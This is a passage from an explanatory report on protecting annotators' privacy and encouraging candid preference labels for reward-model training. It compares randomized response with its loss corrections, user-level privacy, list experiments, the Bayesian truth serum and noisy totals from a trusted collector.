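Training without correcting for the flipped labels reduced the gap by almost three quarters but accuracy by only 4.5 points, because flipping weakens preferences without reversing them on average. Correction can restore the average strength of preferences, but not the information lost to the noise. At an epsilon of 0.5, it nearly quadrupled the gap, from 0.040 to 0.154, but accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 59.4%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

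### The corrected loss

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proposed the first correction designed for reward models. They replace the usual penalty for each label with

−p × log P(recorded winner) + (1 − p) × log P(recorded loser)

The first term is the ordinary penalty, scaled by p. The second term pushes the model further towards each label than usual, which offsets the shrinkage. Averaged over the possible flips, the total equals 2p − 1 times the ordinary penalty on the annotator's real preference, so the same scores minimize both.

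In the immigration example, 60% of the labels favor the cautious answer and 40% the blunt one. Collecting terms, the average penalty is

−0.35 × log P(cautious) − 0.15 × log P(blunt)

This is lowest when the cautious answer has a probability of 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%, which restores the gap of 0.85.

The correction can go wrong when labels are scarce, as Warner's formula can. If by chance only 20% of the labels on a comparison favor the blunt answer, when flipping alone should produce 25%, the corrected penalty keeps falling without limit as the model scores the blunt answer further below the other. A comparison with a single label always has this problem if the model can set its scores freely. Chowdhury and colleagues limit how large the scores can be, and their reward model must use the same features for every comparison, so it can't fit each label separately.

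A more obvious correction is to build the flip into the probability and use the penalty

−log(p × P(recorded winner) + (1 − p) × P(recorded loser))

This penalty cannot fall without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues considered it but could prove that it worked only when epsilon was above a certain threshold, so they recommended their own version. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, showed that the method is near-optimal at any epsilon and that the threshold came from the earlier proof. They also compared these two penalties and a third, based on squared errors, by training GPT2-large on a small set of financial comparisons at an epsilon of 0.5. With all three, the trained model beat its starting version roughly 64% to 66% of the time, so the choice of correction seems to matter much less than making one.

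Jiang and colleagues present their correction as an alternative to randomized response. Their software computes the training signal from the real label and then randomly rescales it. Algebraically, though, each update equals the one the 2023 penalty would give on a flipped label, divided by 2p − 1. A developer could therefore get the same benefit from flipped labels alone, without holding the real ones as in Jiang and colleagues' set-up.

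### What the noise costs

To measure the cost, Chowdhury and colleagues assumed that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features. With n labels, the error in the estimated weights is at most about

constant × (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) × √(d / n)

The fraction involving epsilon equals 1 / (2p − 1), which is 2 for the spinner in the example and 20 at an epsilon of 0.1. The square of this fraction is the sample-size multiplier for an evenly split question. Chowdhury and colleagues also proved that no other way of randomizing labels could do better at the same epsilon by more than a constant factor, but that constant can be large because it grows exponentially with the largest score gap the model allows. They checked the theory only on simulated comparisons with up to ten features.

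Wu and colleagues extended the analysis from the reward model to the language model trained with it. They measured how far the language model falls short of the best one possible under the same objective. When the developer trains on a fixed set of labels, n randomized labels are about as useful as (2p − 1)² × n ordinary ones. Their method reduces the effect of noise by lowering the scores of answers for which the data provide little information.

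Wu and colleagues also studied online training, in which the language model keeps producing new answers for annotators to compare. One answer in each pair comes from the current best version of the model, and the other from a version that favors answers with uncertain scores. The total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, although randomization multiplies it by 1 / (2p − 1)². This method is too demanding to run on a real language model, so they tested only the version with fixed data.

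They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 38,821 of Anthropic's comparisons. The second column of the table applies their rule for what randomized labels are worth.

| Training | Equivalent number of ordinary labels | Win rate on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | 53.8% |
| Epsilon 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Epsilon 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Epsilon 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without noise | 38,821 | 70.4% |

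At an epsilon of 0.1, the model learned nothing measurable from nearly 39,000 labels. The DPO model used a different training method, so the gap between the last two rows is not entirely due to noise. Wu and colleagues did not report results for their own method without noise, which would have separated the two effects.

A developer might try to recover some accuracy by using what it already knows about likely answers. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does this for other types of label, such as the category of an image. A model first predicts how likely each label is, and the software then randomizes only among the more plausible ones. For a given epsilon, this maximizes the chance that the recorded label is correct.

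The same rule could hide minority views if it were applied to preferences. When there are only two options and the model gives one of them a probability above p, the software records that option whatever the annotator chose. If the model predicted that 80% of people would prefer the cautious answer and p were 0.75, every label would be "cautious". This would fully protect each annotator's privacy, but the developer would learn nothing about the minority.

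### One hundred labels from one person

The guarantees above protect one label at a time, but annotators usually give many. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, showed that flipping each label independently works badly for protecting all of one person's labels together.

Suppose an annotator uses the usual spinner to label 100 comparisons. Each label has an epsilon of 1.1, so the worst-case bound for all 100 is 110. This bound is meaningless in practice, because it allows the labels to multiply an observer's odds by 3^100, a 48-digit number.

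The worst case requires all 100 labels to depend on the same preference and none of them to be flipped. Typically, about 25 would be flipped and would cancel out another 25, leaving a factor of 3 to the power of 50, which would still make the observer practically certain of her preference. But if only one of the comparisons concerns immigration and the others reveal nothing about her views on it, the epsilon for those views is just that label's 1.1.

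To limit the total epsilon for all 100 labels to 1.1, the developer would have to give each label an epsilon of 0.011. The software would then record the real preference only 50.3% of the time. By Wu and colleagues' rule, the 100 labels would be worth about 0.003 of an ordinary label, while a single label with an epsilon of 1.1 is worth 0.25. The developer would therefore learn about 80 times as much by asking her only one question.

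Zhang, Lei and colleagues found that, in general, if a fixed number of people each give m labels, the error grows in proportion to the square root of m when m is large. Extra labels normally divide the error by the square root of m, but splitting epsilon among them multiplies it by m.

Their alternative uses the original labels. During training, the software averages the changes each person's labels would make to the model, drops people whose averages differ too much from most others', and adds noise to the rest. More labels per person then improve the estimate. In a test on summaries, with 50 labels from each of 1,800 people, the resulting model beat its starting version 39% of the time at an epsilon of 3 and 63% at an epsilon of 8.

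This approach has two drawbacks for an annotator with an unpopular view. The company sees all her real labels, and the software may drop her because she consistently disagrees with the majority. Dropping outliers reduces the noise needed to protect everyone else, but it could remove the opinions the developer hoped to uncover.

### An experiment with the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in more than 120 societies about politics, religion, gender and other topics on which some might hide their views. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used the survey to compare ways of training models privately. They had an AI model reword 94 of its questions 20 times each, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B to predict the median answer. They trained on 1,500 of the reworded questions and tested on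 380, keeping all versions of a question in the same set.

Their error measure is the average distance between the predicted and actual medians, as a fraction of the answer scale. Missing by one point on a four-point scale, for example, counts as an error of 0.33. They compared three methods:

- Randomized response, which sometimes replaces the median with another answer chosen at random.
- The exponential mechanism, which draws the label at random but favors answers that many respondents gave.
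- DP-SGD, which leaves the labels alone and adds noise to the updates during training.

Randomized response had the lowest error at most values of epsilon. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best results were:

| Method | Lowest error | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.092 | None |
| Randomized response | 0.089 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

These values of epsilon are far too high to offer much deniability. On a question with four possible answers, randomized response replaces the label with probability 3 / (e^ε + 3), which is more than half at an epsilon of 1 but only 2% at 5. At 9, the software changes fewer than one label in 2,000, or on average less than one of the 1,500 labels Qi and colleagues trained on. The best result for randomized response is therefore practically a result for training without noise. Its slight advantage over the model trained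 without noise may be chance, since each result comes from a single run.

The error measure is also lenient, because it depends only on the answer the model rates most likely. Flipping leaves the true answer more common than any single alternative, so a model can do well on this measure without any correction. In a second test, on a set of opinion questions called GlobalOpinionQA, the model had to match the full distribution of opinion in each country. Training without noise raised the similarity score from 0.686 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. With randomized response, the score reached 0.836 at an epsilon of 5 but only 0.748 at an epsilon of 1.

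Qi and colleagues observe that strong privacy preserved more diversity in the model's answers. The most likely answer had an average probability below 51%, compared with 58% in the target data. The model therefore spread its answers more evenly than the public does, which does not make it a more faithful picture of public opinion. The extra diversity may be the same shrinkage that weakens preferences in a reward model, because uncorrected flipping makes any distribution flatter.

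In the main experiment, the protection also came only after participants had revealed what they were willing to in an interview or questionnaire. The software randomized the median of a group's answers, not each respondent's own answer.

### Noise that comes after the answer

None of these experiments could have made an annotator more candid. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated their labels, and the financial comparisons that Weng and colleagues used came from GPT-4o. The other experiments added noise to existing datasets, whose contributors did not know that anyone would later randomize their answers. The theory also assumes that annotators are honest. In Weng and colleagues' online method, for example, one of the user's steps is "Generate true label".

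The tests then measure how well a model reproduces the labels people originally gave. If self-censorship has cut the blunt answer's share of those labels from 30% to 20%, randomly flipping some of the labels and correcting for the flips gives 20% again, so the method passes the test.

Such a test could even give a model trained on more honest labels a worse score. Suppose every annotator trusted the spinner enough to answer honestly, and the reward model learned the correct 30%. On labels from direct questioning, it would do worse than a model that had learned 20%, because those labels contain the same self-censorship that produced the 20% figure.

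Weng and colleagues come closest to the problem by allowing a fixed share of labels, α, to be false for reasons other than the flip. With enough data, the noise from flipping averages out, but the error from these false labels remains. That error is proportional to α if the labels become false before the flip, and to α / (2p − 1) if they become false afterwards, because correcting for the flip then magnifies it.

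Self-censorship is an error before the flip, and refusing to give the reply that a spinner requires is an error after it. In the immigration example, suppose a tenth of all labels become "cautious" regardless of what they would have been. The corrected estimate falls from 30% to 27% if this happens before the flip, and to 22% if it happens after. Randomized response is supposed to reduce the first kind of error, but the studies of forced replies suggest that it can create the second. Weng and colleagues' formulas cannot show which effect is larger because they hold α fixed as epsilon changes.

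Candor also depends on where the noise enters, since that determines who can see the real label.

| Where the noise enters | Who sees the real label | Who it is hidden from |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's device | Only the annotator | The developer and everyone who receives the data later |
| The developer's server, before storage | The developer, briefly | Anyone who later gets access to the stored data |
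| The training process | The developer, for as long as it keeps the data | People who examine the trained model |

Chowdhury and colleagues found that when noise is added during training, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, compared with 1/√n when each label is randomized separately. With 10,000 labels, that makes the extra error about 100 times smaller, leaving other factors aside. But adding noise during training protects an annotator only from outsiders who study the model, not from the employer who decides whether she keeps her job.

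Ghazi and colleagues randomize each label once, so the developer can train on it repeatedly without weakening the guarantee. Jiang and colleagues add fresh noise whenever training uses a label. Each additional pass through the data would add another epsilon to the total, so they make only one pass.

If a developer randomly flipped a quarter of the direct labels it already holds, the result would have the same statistical properties as if software had flipped the same answers on annotators' devices, but it would still contain all the original self-censorship. Noise added after collection can encourage candor only if the developer promised it before the work began and annotators believed the promise, as with Chassang and Zehnder's hard garbling.

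A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study of whether annotators choose differently when they know their labels will be randomized. Researchers could test this by telling one group of annotators in advance that software will flip a quarter of their labels before anyone sees them. A second group would label the same comparisons without being told this, and the researchers would flip a quarter of those labels afterwards. Both datasets would contain the same amount of deliberate noise, so any consistent difference between the resulting reward models would come from what the first group was told. Including harmless comparisons would show whether knowing about the flipping had made people more candid or just more careless.

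## Other ways to get candid answers

Developers can make annotators feel safer without flipping labels, and a method that made annotators just as candid with less noise than Warner's spinner would cost less. Survey researchers have tried letting people answer without an interviewer, asking only for a count that includes the sensitive answer, paying for honesty and promising confidentiality.

### Answering alone and without a name

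Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about good and bad parts of their academic record. They randomly assigned each person to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, then checked the answers against the university's records. People who answered on the web admitted to more of the bad parts, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated system fell in between. Annotators usually work alone at a screen, so they already have this advantage.

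Kreuter and colleagues also found that whether people considered a question sensitive depended partly on their own record. Annotators' preferences may similarly affect which comparisons they consider sensitive. Someone who prefers the cautious answer about immigration may not find the comparison awkward, so a developer who asks a panel to rate the comparison's sensitivity should ask how a person who preferred the blunt answer would feel.

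The next step is anonymity, or not recording who gave which label. It adds no noise, and every label can still be used to train a reward model. But people may hold back even when nobody can identify them. In an American experiment on sexuality, people seem to have underreported anti-gay sentiment under anonymous and very private conditions, since a version of the list method gave higher estimates. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013), a paper on paying people to be honest, describes a survey of adolescents by Turner and colleagues. Reports of injecting drugs tripled when the adolescents heard the questions through headphones and answered on a keyboard instead of filling in an ordinary anonymous questionnaire. Neither result comes from comparing answers with records of what was true.

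Lelkes and colleagues found in 2012 that complete anonymity can make answers less accurate, because it removes accountability. This is a serious problem for paid annotation, where people may earn more by working faster and the company relies on gold questions to catch those who rush.

Suppose anonymity makes everyone candid about immigration, but a fifth of annotators start clicking at random. The blunt answer would then get 34% of the labels. That is closer to the true 30% than the 20% it gets when a third of the people who prefer it hide their preference. But if 95% of careful annotators prefer one of two recipes, the random clicking would lower that recipe's share to 86%. The labels would become more accurate for a few sensitive comparisons but less accurate for all the ordinary ones.

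As with randomization, the developer could limit anonymity to the sensitive comparisons. Annotators would still have to believe that the software had removed their names.

Another easy measure is to let people skip sensitive questions, as Gregori, de Jong and Pieters suggest in *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers*. A skip button probably wouldn't improve preference labels much, because people with something to hide are the most likely to use it. If 100 of the 300 annotators who prefer the blunt answer skipped the comparison, the developer would count 200 votes for that answer out of 900, or 22%, compared with 20% if those 100 lied. The developer could at least tell from the number of skips that the comparison made people uncomfortable.

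### Hiding a preference in a count

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count, so annotators don't have to roll dice or say anything false. A developer could give half the annotators three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other half the same three plus "I prefer the blunt answer", then ask each annotator only how many are true. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.8, the difference of 0.3 means that an estimated 30% prefer the blunt answer.

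*Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Coutts and Jann, 2011) compared the list method with several forced-response versions of randomized response. Respondents had little trust in randomized response and often failed to answer. It also produced many false "no" replies, especially to the more sensitive questions. The list method did well on every measure, and its estimates looked more plausible, although plausibility is a weaker test than comparison with records. In the Mississippi telephone survey, where researchers knew the true vote, randomized response came closer to it than the list method did.

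Results for voter turnout also differed between settings. Holbrook and Krosnick's *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* found that in a national telephone survey, the list method significantly reduced claims of having voted, but internet surveys did not show the same reduction. People answering alone online may have felt less pressure to exaggerate.

The list method seems to change answers on average. The gain of 8.9 percentage points comes from a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 54 studies. The gain varied with the number of harmless items, whether the topic was desirable or undesirable, and whether the culture was individualist or collectivist. Wolter and Diekmann cite Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, as another meta-analysis in which the list method outperformed direct questions on average.

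These averages have the same weakness as those for randomized response, because errors can also raise an estimate. Rinken and colleagues note in *Response Error in a List Experiment* that a growing number of researchers worry about mistakes unrelated to hiding the truth. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four. The difference is half an item, so the method counts half of them as preferring the blunt answer. Random answers pull the crosswise model's estimates towards 50% in the same way.

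In five of Wolter and Diekmann's six tests, the list estimate for a condition that almost nobody has did not differ significantly from zero. In the sixth, the estimate was that 9.6% of the Swiss panel had received a donated organ. They also describe less reassuring results from other teams, including Riambau and Ostwald's estimate that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore. Kuhn and Vivyan checked reported turnout against official records in New Zealand and London. The list method did not make nonvoters more honest, and it misclassified more voters as nonvoters than direct questioning did, yet its overall estimate looked closer to the truth.

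List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless items add variation of their own and half the annotators never see the sensitive one. If each of the three harmless statements is true of half the annotators, independently of the others, the variance is

variance = (4 × 0.75 + 2 × π(1 − π)) / n

where 0.75 is the variance of the harmless count. With 1,000 annotators and a true share of 30%, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, against 3.1 for Warner's spinner. A developer would need about 16,300 answers to match 1,000 honest direct ones. Harmless statements that nearly everyone answers the same way would reduce the noise, but they would also make the sensitive answer easier to guess.

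The protection also fails for an annotator who reports that all four items apply to her, because that count reveals that she prefers the blunt answer. With these statements, one in eight of the people who prefer it would have a true count of four, and they have an obvious reason to say "three" instead.

The main difficulty for preference annotation is that a count can't serve as a label. With randomized response, every reply is a noisy vote for one of the two answers, and a corrected training penalty can use it. An annotator given the short list reveals nothing about the comparison. Neither does one who reports "two" on the long list, because with these statements that count is equally likely whichever answer she prefers. A count of one or three shifts the odds by a factor of three. Gregori and colleagues describe newer techniques that turn such clues into probabilities for each person, but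 they need information from other parts of the survey. With three annotators per comparison, the developer could not even get a useful estimate of the difference between the two groups. The method could still reveal whether annotators were hiding their views on a few important comparisons, if hundreds of people judged each one.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

A developer cannot pay annotators for telling the truth in the ordinary way, since it doesn't know what they really prefer. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule that does not require this knowledge, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

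score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted on average. The average is a geometric mean, and the predictions are scored separately.

The rule relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, which psychologists have found in many experiments. In the original study, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many other students would do it than students who refused.

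In the immigration example, suppose annotators who prefer the blunt answer predict that 35% of people will choose it, while those who prefer the cautious answer predict that 20% will. If each annotator knows that the two groups predict differently and treats her own prediction as correct, she expects the following scores (using natural logarithms).

| Annotator's real preference | Expected score for choosing "blunt" | Expected score for choosing "cautious" |
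|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Cautious answer | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Both kinds of annotator expect to earn more by telling the truth. A person who prefers the blunt answer thinks others underestimate how many people agree with her, so she expects her answer to be surprisingly common, even if she doesn't think she is in the majority. If everyone is honest, 30% choose the blunt answer and the average prediction is about 24%, so the blunt answer scores 0.24 and the cautious one −0.07. Annotators who chose the cautious answer couldn't have known beforehand that they would score lower this time.

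Weaver and Prelec tested the rule by asking people which names and terms they recognized, a third of which did not exist. In the first experiment, 133 people answered about 72 items. Some won $25 if their total score was in the top third, while others had a one-in-three chance of the same prize whatever they answered. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

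| Incentives | Real items recognized | Invented items "recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive either way | 58% | 20% |
| Paid to claim recognition | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum and paid to claim recognition | 57% | 14% |

The scoring canceled the effect of the bribe without making people deny what they knew. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests that part of the improvement came from answering more carefully.

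Weaver and Prelec had told people that honesty paid, and that promise alone might have made them more honest. They therefore gave 27 other people payments based on the scores without explaining them or asking for honesty. This group claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. In another experiment, the researchers paid 70 people for each item they claimed to recognize. People who had signed an oath to tell the truth still claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those scored with the truth serum.

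The experiment closest to preference annotation was a vote on whether to give $4 per participant to an American arts agency. When the result was binding, 44% voted in favor, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%, or 50% among people who had practiced with the scoring. These groups were small, with 114 people in total.

A larger survey applied the method to behavior that people want to hide. The researchers asked academic psychologists at American universities whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. In one group, each respondent's truthfulness score determined the size of a donation to a charity of their choice. This let the researchers reward honesty without linking payments to named people.

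| Practice | Admitted without the truth serum | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the first two differences remained significant after a correction for testing ten practices. Still, the effect tended to be larger for practices that people found harder to defend, as one would expect if the incentive made them more candid. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that the survey overestimated how common these practices are. They asked German psychologists how often they had repeated each practice, not only whether they had ever done it, and found far lower rates. This criticism matters less for the comparison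 between the two groups, because both answered the same questions.

The truth serum fits pairwise judgments better than a list does, because each annotator still gives an ordinary label. Predicting other people's choices takes extra effort, but Weaver and Prelec point out that a small random group could supply the predictions for everyone. The scores also need several people per comparison. In their second experiment, scores were fairly stable with about ten or more people, but many preference datasets have three or fewer labels per comparison.

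Fear of an employer is a bigger obstacle. The second experiment paid $1.50 per point, so an annotator with the expectations in the example would gain about 75 cents by honestly choosing the blunt answer. That is little compensation if she thinks she could lose weeks of work for it. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that even large payments might not be enough for stigmatized topics, partly because paying people according to their answers makes anonymity difficult. They also doubt that money can correct answers that people have distorted without realizing it.

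The rule could even discourage candor in a group that already censors itself. If a third of the annotators who prefer the blunt answer choose the cautious one, and nobody foresees this, the blunt answer's share of the labels falls to 20% while the average prediction stays at about 24%. The blunt answer then scores −0.17 and the cautious one +0.06. Annotators who saw their scores after each comparison would learn that cautious answers score higher. Weaver and Prelec note that honesty is only one of the rule's equilibria, so a developer can't rely on the formula alone to produce it.

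### Real labels in trusted hands

The last alternative is to collect honest labels openly and protect them afterwards. The usual first step is to store names separately from answers, but *Differentially private survey research* (Evans, King and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is not enough. Postal code, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. The Census Bureau re-identified the answers of 52 million people in supposedly anonymous data from 2010. Evans and colleagues did the same on a small scale with a survey about Mississippi's referendum on whether life begins at conception. A preference dataset that includes annotators' ages, locations and written explanations could expose them in the same way.

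They propose adding noise and distinguish five points where it can enter, from the respondent's own spinner to the published results. As in model training, adding it later reduces accuracy less but requires trusting more people with the real labels.

The collector could count the real labels and add random noise only to the total. For an epsilon of 1.1, the standard method typically changes the count by about 1.3 people. Among 1,000 annotators, that is 0.13 percentage points, which is small compared with the ordinary sampling error of 1.4 points. The developer would need about 1,008 answers to match the precision of 1,000 answers without noise, compared with 4,570 using Warner's spinner at the same epsilon.

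The advantage shrinks if the collector publishes many results about the same people. To keep each person's total epsilon at 1.1 across 100 comparisons, the collector would have to add 100 times as much noise to each result, or about 13 points. If annotators instead randomized their own replies under the same limit, the standard error for each comparison would be about 288 points.

This method supplies accurate totals but not labels for individual comparisons, so a developer who wants a reward model would have to let the collector train it and add the noise during training. The collector also has to be careful about what it publishes, because Evans and colleagues warn that researchers can leak information by letting private data influence which analyses they report.

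If the employer collects the labels, this could reassure an annotator who worries that her neighbors will find her in a public dataset, but not one who fears the employer. An independent organization could instead collect the labels, score the gold questions and pass on only noisy totals or a trained model. Annotators would then have to trust only that organization.

### The methods side by side

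Gregori and colleagues rate eight survey techniques on similar grounds. They rate randomized response and the crosswise model highest on privacy but low on efficiency, and the truth serum moderate on privacy and high on efficiency. They also consider the crosswise model easy to understand, which is hard to reconcile with its error rates in online tests. The table below compares the methods for preference annotation. Its third column uses the immigration example, in which 30% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, and assumes that everyone answers honestly and carefully.

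| Method | Protection from the employer | Answers needed to match 1,000 honest direct ones | Extra effort for the annotator | Evidence of more truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels, completed alone | Good if the employer really discards names | 1,000 | None | Records show that web answers are more accurate than telephone answers, but full anonymity can reduce accuracy |
| List experiment | Good, except for people to whom every item applies | About 16,300 | Reading and counting several statements | Higher estimates on average, with mixed results against known truth |
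| Bayesian truth serum | None, because pay depends on the answers | 1,000, plus predictions | Predicting what others will choose | Fewer false claims in experiments, but little testing on sensitive topics |
| Noise added to totals by a trusted collector | None if the employer is the collector, good if an independent body is | About 1,008 | None | Some effect on willingness to share data, but little evidence on truthfulness |
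| Warner's spinner at p = 0.75 | Partial for each reply, and weaker over many related replies | About 4,570 | Following the spinner on every sensitive comparison | Related designs did well in Mississippi and the Dutch fraud study, but no better than direct questions in several others |
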